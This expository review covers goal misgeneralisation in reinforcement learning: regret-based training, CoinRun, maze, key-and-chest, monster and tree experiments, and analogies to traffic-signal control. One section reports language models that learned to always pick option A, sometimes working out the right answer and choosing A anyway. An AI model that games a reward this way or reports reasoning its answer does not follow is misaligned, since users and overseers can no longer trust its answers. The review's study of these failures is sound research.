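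minimise over π: max G(π; θ), with the maximum taken over all configurations θ

They prove that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, then

V(π; deployment) ≥ max V(π′; deployment) − ε

This holds for every deployment distribution over the same set of configurations. With ε = 0.02, the shortfall in deployment is at most 0.02 whatever the share α, whereas under the other objective it could exceed 0.45.

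The proof uses the theorem's assumption that a policy can observe θ. One policy could therefore act optimally in every configuration, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of that minimum has regret of at most ε in every configuration, so its average regret over the deployment distribution is also at most ε.

The argument does not depend on the proxy goal, and it rules out capability failures as well as wrong goals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that only policies with this property stay within ε of the best under every possible distribution. The theorem is therefore close to a restatement of what it means to perform well under every distribution, and finding such a policy remains difficult.

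Researchers try to do so with *unsupervised environment design*, in which a second program searches for configurations where the current policy has high regret and the policy trains on them. At the junction, a policy that neglected east–west traffic would have high regret under swapped demand, so the search would supply more swapped demand until neglecting that traffic was no longer advantageous. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) describes this as a game between two players. If the game reaches an equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, and the rewards meet certain conditions, the policy must be able to solve every solvable configuration. According to Abdel Sadek and colleagues, if the search only comes within δ of the highest regret at equilibrium, the limit on the deployment shortfall rises from ε to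 ε + δ.

### Experiments in three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared the two objectives in mazes on a 13-by-13 grid, where a simulated mouse has up to 128 steps to collect rewards. They varied the share of distinguishing mazes in training from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and tested the trained policies on distinguishing mazes.

For the average-return objective, they used *domain randomisation*, which draws training mazes from a fixed distribution. The last column of the table gives the approximate share of distinguishing mazes that domain randomisation needed to avoid goal misgeneralisation.

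| Environment | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests, which uses up keys | Collect keys as well as opening chests | 10% |

Below these shares, the policies still did well in non-distinguishing mazes. In distinguishing mazes, they scored badly on the intended goal but well on the proxy or, in Keys and Chests, carried more keys than they could use. Unlike a low score alone, this behaviour is direct evidence of a wrong goal.

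In Cheese on a Dish, the network's input favoured the proxy because it included six identical maps of the dish's position and only one of the cheese's. When the researchers reduced the six to one, domain randomisation became fairly robust even with few mazes that distinguished the cheese from the dish. Adding copies back made the agent much more prone to pursue the dish. The copies contained no new information about the task, so the result supports Langosco and colleagues' expectation that easily learned features favour a proxy.

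The regret-based methods differ in how they find training mazes. *Robust prioritised level replay* samples mazes from the ordinary training distribution and keeps 4,096 with high estimated regret for the policy to train on. *ACCEL* also makes random changes to the stored mazes and keeps the changed mazes that have high regret. In the main experiments, these changes could, for example, move walls or the mouse's starting point, but they could not turn a non-distinguishing maze into a distinguishing one.

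Both methods usually trained the policy on many more distinguishing mazes than random sampling would have. In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods avoided misgeneralisation when 1% of the underlying mazes were distinguishing, a tenth of the share domain randomisation needed. The strongest combination, ACCEL with exact regret, was robust in all three environments at every nonzero share of distinguishing mazes the researchers tested. They calculated exact regret by solving each maze with a separate algorithm.

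Longer training was only a partial substitute. In Cheese on a Dish with 0.1% distinguishing mazes, domain randomisation gradually stopped misgeneralising after 200 million steps. At smaller shares, even 1,500 million steps did not make domain randomisation as robust as most of the regret-based methods were after 200 million. The regret-based methods took about twice the computing time for the same number of training steps because they also had to evaluate candidate mazes.

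Every method except ACCEL with exact regret still had trouble when distinguishing mazes were too rare for the search to find. When the training distribution contained none, there were none to amplify, and ACCEL could prevent misgeneralisation only if its edits were allowed to create them, for example by moving the cheese. Tests with the cheese in 122 positions also revealed blind spots, positions where a policy did badly although it could find the cheese elsewhere.

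The method's worst result came in Keys and Chests, where ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation when it used an estimate of regret. Exact regret is not normally available, so the researchers also tried estimating it as the highest return any version of the policy had achieved in a maze minus the current policy's average return there. Distinguishing mazes in this environment have ten keys but only three chests, so a high return is unlikely to occur by chance. If no version of the policy has done well in a maze, the estimated regret is low even when a better return is possible, and the search skips the mazes that would have corrected the policy.

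*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes such estimation errors as a fundamental challenge for the approach. They can also go the other way, when the search keeps choosing tasks where the policy does badly because of randomness. Traffic control would be prone to both. A demand pattern that no controller has yet handled well would seem to have little avoidable delay. A simulated hour with unusually convenient arrivals could set a standard that no policy can meet on average, so its demand pattern would seem to have avoidable delay when it has none.

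### Why the worst return is a poor guide

A simpler way to aim for robustness is to train a policy where its return is lowest, which requires no estimate of the best achievable return. However, the return may be low in some configurations because no policy could do better. Such configurations limit the worst-case return, and once a policy reaches that limit, improving it elsewhere does not improve the training objective. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that goal misgeneralisation is then possible again.

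They confirmed the problem by changing the search to look for low return instead of high regret. In Cheese in the Corner, for most settings of the training distribution, walls cut the mouse off from the cheese in about 80% of the mazes this search stored, compared with about 18% of ordinary non-distinguishing mazes. Policies trained this way failed even in ordinary mazes, probably because they hardly ever received a reward to learn from. A search based on regret quickly discards mazes with unreachable cheese, because a policy that scores zero where zero is the maximum has no regret.

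The traffic equivalent would be a saturated road, although this is inferred from experiments on mazes and was not tested. At the constructed junction, suppose one policy favours north–south traffic and another divides the green according to demand. Under the overload, queues grow by 480 vehicles an hour with either policy. Under swapped demand, they grow by 360 with the first policy and not at all with the second. If these are the hardest conditions in the set, both policies have a worst result of 480, so an objective based on worst-case return rates them equally. Their worst avoidable growth, however, is 360 for the first and 0 for the second. Searching for the longest queues would therefore lead to training under the overload, where favouring one street does not make queues grow faster, while searching for regret would lead to training under swapped demand.

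### Correlations that the policy creates

So far, the proxy has matched the intended goal because of the configurations chosen for training. In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) describe another source of misleading correlations, the policy's own behaviour. As a policy's behaviour becomes more regular, it encounters a narrower range of situations, and quantities that would otherwise vary separately become correlated. They call this *policy confounding*.

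One of their examples is a maze with a green goal and a purple goal at the far end. A signal at the start shows which goal is correct, and the agent can remember it. The reward is 1 for reaching the correct goal, −1 for reaching the other, and −0.1 for every step. If the agent always takes one path after a green signal and another after a purple one, its location reveals which signal it received, so it no longer needs to remember the signal. Training on those two paths therefore does not require the network to keep using the signal.

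The formal definition compares what a policy normally encounters with what would happen after an intervention. Let Φ(s) be the part of the state s that the network uses. The policy confounds Φ if, for some state and action,

R(Φ(s), a) ≠ R(do(Φ(s)), a)

or if the same kind of difference appears in the probabilities of what happens next. The left side is the reward when the agent reaches Φ(s) by following its policy. On the right, do(Φ(s)) means placing it there regardless of how it would have arrived. An agent that reaches the green goal by its usual path always earns 1. One placed at the green goal might earn 1 or −1, depending on the signal.

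To test whether this happens in practice, Suau and colleagues put ice in the middle of the maze, which made agents slip from one path to the other. Agents trained with PPO could no longer choose the correct goal. Their performance on the icy maze rose early in training, then fell as they committed to particular paths. Performance on the ordinary maze stayed high, so the ordinary training score alone would not have revealed the decline.

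Agents trained with DQN did well on both versions. DQN trains on a store of past experience, which included earlier behaviour that was less routine. Cutting the store from 100,000 experiences to the latest 10,000 weakened the protection against the decline, but the protection returned when the agent kept choosing 10% of its actions at random. For PPO, replacing 20% of actions with random ones also prevented the decline in this maze, but was not enough in another environment, a corridor where the agent must fetch a key before opening a door.

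A follow-up paper, *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025), uses the corridor to examine the *advantage*, which is the return from an action minus the return expected from the situation. A PPO critic makes this comparison possible. In training, the agent starts near the key, so it nearly always has the key when it reaches the cell beside the door. It can then learn to open the door based on its location alone, which fails if it starts beside the door without the key.

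Suau proves that the advantage can be written as

A(s, a) = (1 − p) × (Q(s, a) − Q̃)

where p is the probability of this state and action among all those that look the same to the network, Q(s, a) is the return from them, and Q̃ is the average return from the alternatives. The more common a case is, the closer 1 − p is to zero and the less each instance of it affects learning. In a worked example, moving towards the door has a return of 1 with the key and 0 without it. If the policy takes the best action half the time, the agent has the key on 83% of its visits to the last cell, and the advantages are 0.305 with the key and −0.695 without it. Once it takes the best action 90% of the time, it has the key on 99.9% of visits, and the advantages become 0.006 and −0.994. The rare visit without the key then has a far greater effect on training than any of the routine visits.

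In three simple environments, agents trained on advantages coped with departures from their routine, while agents trained on raw returns did badly. Most PPO software also uses advantages, but rescales them to a standard size in each batch, which removes the effect. Suau suggests that this explains why PPO did badly in the earlier study, and found in the corridor that the rescaling harmed performance away from the usual route. However, leaving out the rescaling does not guarantee success. The theorem also assumes that Q comes at least partly from returns the agent actually received, because a network's estimate of Q could ignore the key too.

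A traffic signal could in principle develop the same sort of habit. If it settles into a regular rhythm, the time a phase has been green may predict how much of the queue is left, and the network might rely on the timer instead of the detectors. Heavier demand would break that relationship. The effect may be weaker than in the mazes, because random arrivals provide some natural variation that the mazes lacked. Suau and colleagues left open how much policy confounding occurs in realistic settings. They also did not test whether the affected agents had a wrong goal in the sense used here, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues treat learned shortcuts in behaviour as a related but separate problem.

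### What the guarantees assume

The theorem about average return shows that a misgeneralising policy can pass training, but it does not show that training is likely to produce one. Policies that pursue the intended goal also come within ε of the best average return, and the theorem does not model the inductive biases that affect which policy training selects. The experiments suggest that the danger varies widely between tasks. In two of the grid worlds, domain randomisation needed about 10% of the mazes to be distinguishing ones, whereas Langosco and colleagues found that randomising 2% of levels greatly reduced the problem in the video game CoinRun. Neither figure can be applied to a junction, where ε is also unknown because nobody knows the best achievable average return.

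The theorem about regret covers only configurations that training can reach. Traffic simulators can generate almost any combination of volumes, but regret-based training would not help with differences in driver behaviour that the simulator cannot represent. The reward must also be correct in the unusual configurations that the search finds. For instance, a delay reward that counted only vehicles on the simulated approaches would leave out those waiting to enter once the queue had filled the road, so a search guided by it could miss serious failures.

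The guarantee is weaker for a traffic signal, whose detectors can't always tell configurations apart. Suppose this leaves every policy with a regret of at least 0.2 on one of two kinds of evening, so that the lowest achievable worst-case regret is 0.2 instead of zero. Training for the lowest worst-case regret then does not reward reducing Sunday regret below 0.2, even if some policy has no regret on Sundays. With ε = 0.02, the guarantee only limits Sunday regret to 0.22. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest a refined objective that keeps reducing regret elsewhere once the worst case cannot improve.

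Regret also does not show whether a policy is doing harm. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, point out that a result short of the best possible can still be better than having no AI system at all. They propose measuring harm against a baseline, the value obtained if nobody deploys the system. For a junction, the natural baseline would be the existing controller. If the best policy would hold average delay to 50 seconds and the learned policy averages 60, regret is 10 seconds regardless of how the old signals performed. But drivers are better off with the learned policy if the old signals averaged 75 seconds, and worse off if they averaged 55.

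## Game experiments that move the reward

In 2022, Langosco and colleagues published the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation in deep reinforcement learning agents. In two experiments, the object that earned the reward was always in the same place during training, so reaching the object and reaching that place required the same behaviour. The researchers then moved the object and watched where the agent went.

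### CoinRun

CoinRun is a platform video game that generates its own levels. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, and reaching it ended the episode.

Langosco and colleagues trained their agents with PPO on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. The network received only the pixels of the current frame and had no memory of earlier ones. In the test levels, the coin was in a random accessible spot. The agents did no further learning during testing, and in the main experiment they had never trained on a level with a displaced coin. They generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level, still avoiding enemies and obstacles.

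The researchers counted two kinds of failure. In a capability failure, the agent died or got stuck, so it reached neither the coin nor the end of the level. In goal misgeneralisation, it missed the coin but reached the end. They measured capability failures on the training levels and goal misgeneralisation on the test levels, so the capability figure doesn't show how often moving the coin caused capability failures. But an agent that reached the end of a test level still had the skill to get there.

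An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes. To allow for this, Langosco and colleagues calculated how often such an agent would hit an invisible coin. Even the agents trained only with coins at the end of the level missed the displaced coin less often than an agent ignoring it would, so the coin may have influenced them somewhat.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) show why success rates in *CoinRun* need a baseline. They trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels, where it got the coin 59.13% of the time. A crude program that chose at random between three ways of moving right got the coin 55.50% of the time. The difference of 3.63 percentage points could reflect the trained agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava, rather than partial success in learning to seek the coin. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the end wall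 with the coin in plain view behind it. Armstrong and colleagues scored the game differently from Langosco and colleagues, so the two sets of rates are not comparable.

Shah and colleagues reproduced the failure with a different training algorithm, V-MPO, and a network with memory, so it doesn't depend on PPO or on a lack of memory. They averaged their results over ten training runs. Their randomly selected recordings, on a page titled *coinrun videos*, show the agent dodging monsters and going to the end of the level, where it runs out of time with no reward.

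### Training with a few displaced coins

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. When these levels made up 2% of training, goal misgeneralisation became much rarer, and larger shares reduced it further.

The original levels varied widely in terrain and enemies, but the agent never lost reward by running to the right-hand end. When the coin is displaced, an agent that runs past it earns nothing, so a small number of these levels taught the agent to pursue the coin after 100,000 varied levels had failed to.

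Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that the CoinRun experiment tried no share between zero and 2%, and their own cheese maze needed about 10%, so the 2% figure is not a threshold. Shah and colleagues instead placed the coin anywhere in the right-hand 20% of each training level. Their agent then collected the coin wherever it was in the test levels, even far to the left of any coin it had met in training. Training therefore did not have to cover every position used in the test, as long as the agent lost reward by ignoring the coin.

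### Probing the actor and the critic

An agent that runs to the end of every level might be trying to move right or to reach the end wall. Langosco and colleagues investigated this by examining the actor, which chooses actions, separately from the critic, which estimates returns.

Across 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. Maps of the pixels that most affected the estimate highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin. The critic had apparently learned to associate reward with the end of the level.

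To test the actor, the researchers made the end wall permeable. An actor whose goal was the wall should stop there, or come back after passing through. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept going right and passed through. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just left of the wall, so the actor was moving away from the position with the highest estimate.

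This result favours "move right" over "reach the wall" as a description of the actor's goal. It is also consistent with other goals that would produce the same behaviour at a permeable wall, such as "get as far as possible from the start". One could also call moving right a reaction rather than a goal. Getting past enemies takes more than a single fixed reaction, but it may not take much skill, since Armstrong and colleagues' crude program collected nearly as many coins as their trained agent.

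The actor and critic disagree even though they share most of their image-processing network and learn from the same episodes. A plausible reason is that they are trained for different tasks. The critic estimates how close the reward is, and the wall is a good landmark for that. The actor only has to choose a good action, and in training moving right was nearly always good. Episodes ended at the coin, so neither was trained on anything beyond the wall.

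Only the actor controls behaviour after training. Anyone who inspected the critic to find the agent's goal would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall. Langosco and colleagues add that, because the actor and critic can differ, an agent could pursue a wrong goal even if its critic had learned the correct values.

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) investigated whether the network registers the coin. Their agent could hand control to an expert policy, trained on randomly placed coins, whenever its choice of action was uncertain. It rarely did so when it came across a coin in the middle of a level. It mostly handed over control at the far right wall, after it had missed the coin.

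The researchers then trained a separate policy on the test levels to decide when to call the expert. When this policy received the game image, it called the expert 11.4% of the time with the coin present and never with it absent. When it received only the agent's internal features, it called the expert 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent, and it tended to do so near ledges, where many of the coins lay. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal features do not capture the coin's existence. The evidence is indirect, since the features might contain information that the second policy failed to use. It is consistent with the critic's insensitivity to the coin, but less so with the finding that Langosco and colleagues' agents missed the coin less often than an agent that ignored it would.

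### Cheese in the corner of a maze

In another game, a mouse has to find cheese in a randomly generated maze. Langosco and colleagues always put the cheese in the upper right corner during training and then moved it to random positions. The mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner.

The researchers then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner, and increased the region's size from 1 to 16. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere. But the agents kept using the corner as a proxy until the region was quite large, which the researchers found somewhat surprising, since going to the corner no longer guaranteed a reward.

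How much reward a detour loses may explain part of this. An agent that heads for the corner first and then looks for nearby cheese loses only a few steps. With the discount factor of 0.999 used in these experiments, a ten-step detour lowers the return by about 1%. In CoinRun, a displaced coin could be anywhere in the level, so an agent that runs to the end first could lose the whole reward.

Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with region sizes up to 10 and tried to correct the agent partway through training. They ran it in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, had the language model GPT-4 Turbo choose the better run from each of 1,800 pairs, and trained a new reward function on those choices. The agent then finished training in the original mazes with the new reward. This improved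 test scores at seven region sizes, with the largest gain at size 4.

Penalising the agent for ignoring the cheese did not help at size 1. Going to the corner and going to the cheese were the same behaviour in those mazes, so an agent that went to the corner never incurred the penalty. Correcting the agent would have required different mazes.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, give a more complicated account of what such an agent learns. They studied one of Langosco and colleagues' networks, trained with the cheese in a region of 5 by 5 squares. In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner split, the mouse reached the cheese roughly 71% of the time. Three measures of distance between the cheese, the corner and the fork predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy. The mouse was more likely to reach cheese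 that was close in a straight line, even when the researchers accounted for path length.

Mini and colleagues also found that 11 of the 128 channels in the middle of the network tracked the position of the cheese. To test whether the network used these channels, they replaced the channels' values with values from other mazes. The mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the other maze had the cheese in a different place, but in only 11% when the cheese was in the same place. They could often send the mouse towards a chosen spot by raising one of the 32,768 values at that stage, though this didn't work for every part of the maze.

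This network had learned both to find the cheese and to go to the corner, and which it did depended on the maze. The researchers describe it as having several context-dependent goals. It may have differed from the CoinRun agent because its cheese moved around within a small region during training, which made the cheese worth tracking, whereas CoinRun's coin was always at the end wall. A policy can pursue the intended goal in some new configurations and a proxy in others, so a few successful tests do not rule out a wrong goal.

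A goal is easier to identify when people can read the policy itself. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a decision tree policy for a grid where the goal is always in the top right corner and the lava never moves. The tree's rules solved that grid, but reading them showed that the agent had not learned to seek the goal in general. Because training used only one layout, though, the tree may have memorised a route instead of learning a wrong goal.

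### Colour against shape

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, so the agent could not rely on position. They then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. In mazes where it could reach the gem without crossing the red line, the agent chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102). Training did not distinguish between seeking lines and seeking yellow objects, so this counts as goal misgeneralisation only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines.

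Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) argue in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* that the original result is relatively weak evidence that such agents favour colour over shape. The game shrinks its image before passing it to the agent, which made the line invisible about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time. In many of the original tests, the gem may therefore have been the only object the agent could see.

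The researchers built a simpler maze in which both objects were always visible and trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training mazes. Most agents still strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred a green line to the gem.

Their proposed explanation is that the network receives the image as separate grids of numbers for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line using either the red or the green grid. An agent that relies on green can detect a yellow gem but not a red line on a black background, so it goes to the gem. Its apparent preference for yellow comes from having learned to look for green. Consistent with this, agents that preferred green lines to red ones also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line, and the first preference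 accounted for 56% of the variation in the second.

This account is incomplete, because agents trained on a red line, which appears in only one grid, split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek could not explain why. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, they also found one rare exception, a highly capable agent that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. The same training procedure can therefore produce policies with different goals, so the results of testing one policy may not hold for another trained in the same way.

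Agents' preferences depend on the objects they trained on as well as on chance. Brown and Young, whose maze agents mostly followed shape, built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from those objects. The model uses the same 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents in their extended dataset. When they fitted it only to agents trained on one object, it still predicted the choices of agents trained on two objects in sequence. Since they trained each agent only once, their results do not show how much chance matters.

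### A version with language models

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) applied the CoinRun design to language models. They used reinforcement learning to train models on multiple-choice maths problems in which the correct answer was always option A. They trained other copies of the models on the same problems with the options shuffled, then tested all the models on 135 new problems with shuffled options.

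Meta's Llama 3.1 8B answered 82% of questions correctly after training with shuffled answer positions. After training with the correct answer always at A, it chose A 94% of the time and answered 31% of questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. The effect varied between models, and the larger Qwen2.5 models kept most of their accuracy.

Unlike a CoinRun agent, the models wrote out their reasoning, which gives evidence about their capability. Some worked out the right number and then chose A anyway. Qwen2.5 3B did this in 19% of its answers according to a check that compared numbers, and in 66% according to a language model judge. The true rate is uncertain, but both measures were close to zero or much lower after shuffled training, so the models had not simply lost the ability to do the maths.

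Mishra and colleagues then trained the affected models for 200 more steps with shuffled options. Some recovered, but others kept choosing A too often. Two of the Qwen2.5 1.5B models still chose A on about 84% of 50 questions from other subjects, such as biology and management. Adding distinguishing configurations late in training may therefore correct a policy only in the configurations it trains on.

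### What moving one feature can show

These experiments reveal wrong goals more directly than a falling score could, because the researchers change one feature and leave the rest of the task nearly the same. A coin halfway along a level is often easier to reach than one at the end because there are fewer obstacles before it, so an agent that runs past it and finishes the level probably had the skill to collect it. Heavier traffic is harder for any controller, so a lower score there does not show whether the controller has the wrong goal or lacks skill.

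These experiments cannot show how often wrong goals arise in tasks that were not designed to expose them. The researchers chose games in which they expected a proxy to work, then tested the agents where it would fail. For the cheese experiment, they had to alter a maze game that originally placed the cheese at random. CoinRun is a partial exception, though a single game is not enough to estimate a rate. Trinh and colleagues trained their agent on the original game, where the coin is at the far right, so the game's makers had created the ambiguity without setting out to study wrong goals.

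The method also depends on guessing which feature to move. If Ramanauskas and Şimşek had tested their 100 agents only on yellow lines in new mazes, the agents that relied on red and those that relied on green would have looked equally successful.

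## Game experiments that change quantities and time limits

A change in demand alters how much there is of something or how long it goes on, whereas the coin and cheese experiments moved a target from one place to another. Three games change quantities or durations while keeping the task and the reward function fixed. They are the closest controlled parallel to a demand shift, but none of these experiments was about traffic, so the parallel is an inference.

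### Keys and chests

Langosco and colleagues adapted a maze game in which an agent collects keys to open chests, using up one key per chest. The agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, but not for picking up keys. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of the keys could not open anything. Occasionally it headed for the display of keys it already held, in the top right corner of the screen, and spent the rest of the episode trying to collect them while chests stayed shut. The detours look like competent pursuit of the wrong goal. Chasing the display is harder to classify, because it doesn't get the agent more keys.

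Langosco and colleagues describe the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. In training, keys were scarce and chests plentiful, so the main task was finding keys. Picking up a key also comes before every reward and happens at least as often, which may have made it easier to learn as a goal. Unlike running right in CoinRun, which always led to the coin in training, collecting keys was an imperfect proxy even in training, because an agent that did nothing else would have earned no reward. The agent therefore learned to collect keys and open chests, but in a balance that suited mazes with few keys.

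Collecting the surplus keys takes time. With the same discount factor as in the cheese maze, a 50-step detour lowers the value of the last chest by about 5%, while an agent that never gets back to the chest loses its entire value. Langosco and colleagues report a much lower average return in the test mazes than in the training mazes. The lower return is weak evidence by itself, since the number of chests an agent can open may differ between the two kinds of maze. The agent's route is better evidence of what it was pursuing.

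Abdel Sadek and colleagues built a version of the game that avoids most of this difficulty. Their ordinary mazes had three keys and ten chests, and their distinguishing mazes had ten keys and three chests, so the agent could open at most three chests in either kind.

Their program found the best possible return by calculating how long each of the 21,600 orders in which an agent could collect three keys and open three chests would take. This matters because collecting several keys before opening a chest can save time, for example when two keys lie side by side and the chests are far away. A detour for another key is clearly wasteful only once the agent holds a key for every chest it can still open.

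Training only on mazes with plentiful keys did not solve the problem either, because the resulting policies did not do well when keys were scarce. Abdel Sadek and colleagues do not say whether these policies had learned the wrong goal or lacked skill.

The reversed ratio resembles the swapped demand at the constructed junction. In training, keys limited the maze agent's reward and the north–south queue was the main source of possible delay, but in both cases a different factor became more important later. The comparison is limited because a signal controller with a delay reward gets feedback about every waiting vehicle at every decision, while the maze agent gets none until it opens a chest. If key collecting became a proxy because it gave more frequent feedback than the real goal, that reason would apply less to a traffic signal.

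### Monsters and shields

Shah and colleagues built a game in which they changed only the episode length. The agent starts on a 14-by-14 grid with five apples, five shields and five monsters. It earns 1 point for each apple and loses 1 when a monster catches it without a shield. If it has a shield, the collision destroys both the shield and the monster. The monsters chase the agent and sometimes move twice in one turn, so it cannot rely on outrunning them. The best policy is to focus on shields while there are monsters and on apples once they are gone.

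The researchers trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps, with ten training runs for each length. They discarded the best and worst runs in each group and tested the other eight agents on 100 episodes of 200 steps.

Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, so agents trained on 25-step episodes had hardly any experience of a grid without them. In the longer test, these agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields. Overall, they collected more shields and fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost identically to those trained on 200, so training could be shorter than the test as long as it included some time without monsters.

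The agents trained on 200 steps collected more apples under the same conditions, so at least part of the shortfall was avoidable. There is also evidence that the agents trained on 25 steps had not simply lost skill. Once the monsters were gone, the agents trained on 100 and 200 steps picked up shields at about the same rate as an agent moving at random. The agents trained on 25 steps picked up more, which one would not expect if an unfamiliar grid had just made them act erratically. They also continued to collect some apples.

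Shah and colleagues describe a range of goals, from preferring shields only when monsters are present, which is intended, to always preferring them. The agents trained on 25 steps ended up somewhere in the middle. Their training contained evidence against always preferring shields, because they earned a reward for every apple and never for a shield. But that preference reduced their reward very little over 25 steps, so there was little in training to correct it.

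The scores that Brown and Young fitted to their maze agents suggest a way to express such partial preferences. In their model, the probability of choosing object A over object B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

A difference in score of 1 gives a 73% chance of choosing A, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. One could fit separate scores for shields and apples with and without monsters. An agent with the intended goal would strongly prefer shields only while there were monsters, while the preference of an agent trained on 25 steps would presumably shrink too little once the monsters were gone. Nobody appears to have measured this, but it would be more informative than a yes-or-no verdict on whether the agent has the wrong goal.

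Other goals could also have done well in training. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, an online essay, gives the example of collecting exactly five shields and then apples, but concludes from the longer test that the agent probably learned something simpler. The continued shield collecting counts against a five-shield rule, since five shields are enough to destroy all the monsters. However, the simplest goal, always preferring shields, does not exactly fit the agent's behaviour either.

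In a reply to Kaufmann in *All of Maximilian Kaufmann's Comments + Replies*, Rohin Shah recalled that the researchers had planned this mechanism from the beginning and had to adjust the game quite a bit to get relatively clean results. In early versions, agents ran away from the monsters instead of collecting shields, so the researchers made the monsters faster. As with the cheese maze, the result therefore can't be used to estimate how often wrong goals arise.

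Traffic simulations have time limits too. If every training episode lasts an hour and starts with empty roads, a controller will seldom encounter the queues that build up over a whole afternoon. It could learn habits that are harmless for an hour but cause problems over several hours. Again, this is an inference from the game. Simulation studies have measured delay under changed demand, not whether the controller learned the wrong goal.

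### Trees that grow back slowly

In the two games above, the researchers changed the conditions. In a third game, also by Shah and colleagues, the agent changes them itself. It lives on a 10-by-10 grid with ten trees and earns 1 for each tree it chops down. Trees grow back, but more slowly when fewer remain. Whenever there are fewer than ten, the chance that a new one appears in a given step is

r = max(r_min, r_max × log(1 + n) / log(1 + n_max))

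where n is the current number of trees, n_max is 10, r_max is 0.3 and r_min is one in a million. The formula gives these values:

| Trees standing | Chance of a new tree per step | Average wait in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.288 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 0.224 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 0.087 | 11.5 |
| 0 | 0.000001 | 1,000,000 |

Regrowth slows gradually as trees are cut down, and almost stops once none are left. A policy can therefore chop heavily without much harm, as long as it always leaves at least one tree standing.

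There are no separate training and test phases, and the game never resets. The agent learns continuously from 256 copies of the grid. To follow what it was learning, the researchers took the policy at different points and tested it separately on grids where trees regrow at once, so that chopping had no consequences. They calculated its "affinity" for trees as

affinity = (policy's return − random policy's return) / (greedy policy's return − random policy's return)

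The greedy policy always goes for trees. If, given the same number of trees, a random policy chops 10, the greedy policy 50 and the agent 30, the agent's affinity is 0.5. The measure is approximate because the test places trees at random, whereas the trees left in the real game tend to be further from the agent.

At first the agent moved randomly and rarely chopped anything, so there were usually ten trees. As it learned to chop, its reward rose and the number of trees fell. Around the peak in reward, it still had a clear affinity for trees when only one to three remained. It cleared most of the grids and then got almost no reward for a long period. Eventually its affinity at those low numbers fell to near zero, and both the trees and the reward recovered. By the end, it mostly left trees alone when there were six or fewer, chopped readily when there were seven or more, and usually kept six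 to nine standing.

Shah and colleagues plotted one randomly chosen run and reported the same pattern in the others. They did not release the code. *Reproducing the tree gridworld for investigating goal misgeneralization* (2024) presents a version of the gridworld based on their description, with more elaborate graphics. A PPO agent began learning to chop trees in this version, but the author had not yet tried to reproduce the deforestation.

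As this agent got better at the task, it reached conditions it had not experienced. This differs from the policy confounding described earlier, in which a policy's routine behaviour makes separate quantities appear connected. A traffic signal could plausibly cause both kinds of shift. If it learned to clear one street very quickly, more drivers might choose that street, and the demand pattern it had trained on would no longer exist.

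### Slow learning or a wrong goal?

The agents in the monster and tree experiments may instead have had the right goal but learned slowly or estimated long-run reward badly. At its peak, the tree agent had little experience of scarcity, and it eventually learned to harvest sustainably.

Time limits can distort such estimates, because training that treats a cut-off as a real ending gives no value to anything that would have happened afterwards. For tasks with no natural end, *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) recommends still counting the estimated future return when the time limit is reached. But this distortion does not easily explain the monster result. An apple gives a reward immediately, while a shield helps only if a monster attacks later, so ignoring the future should make an agent favour apples. The agents trained on short episodes instead favoured shields too much.

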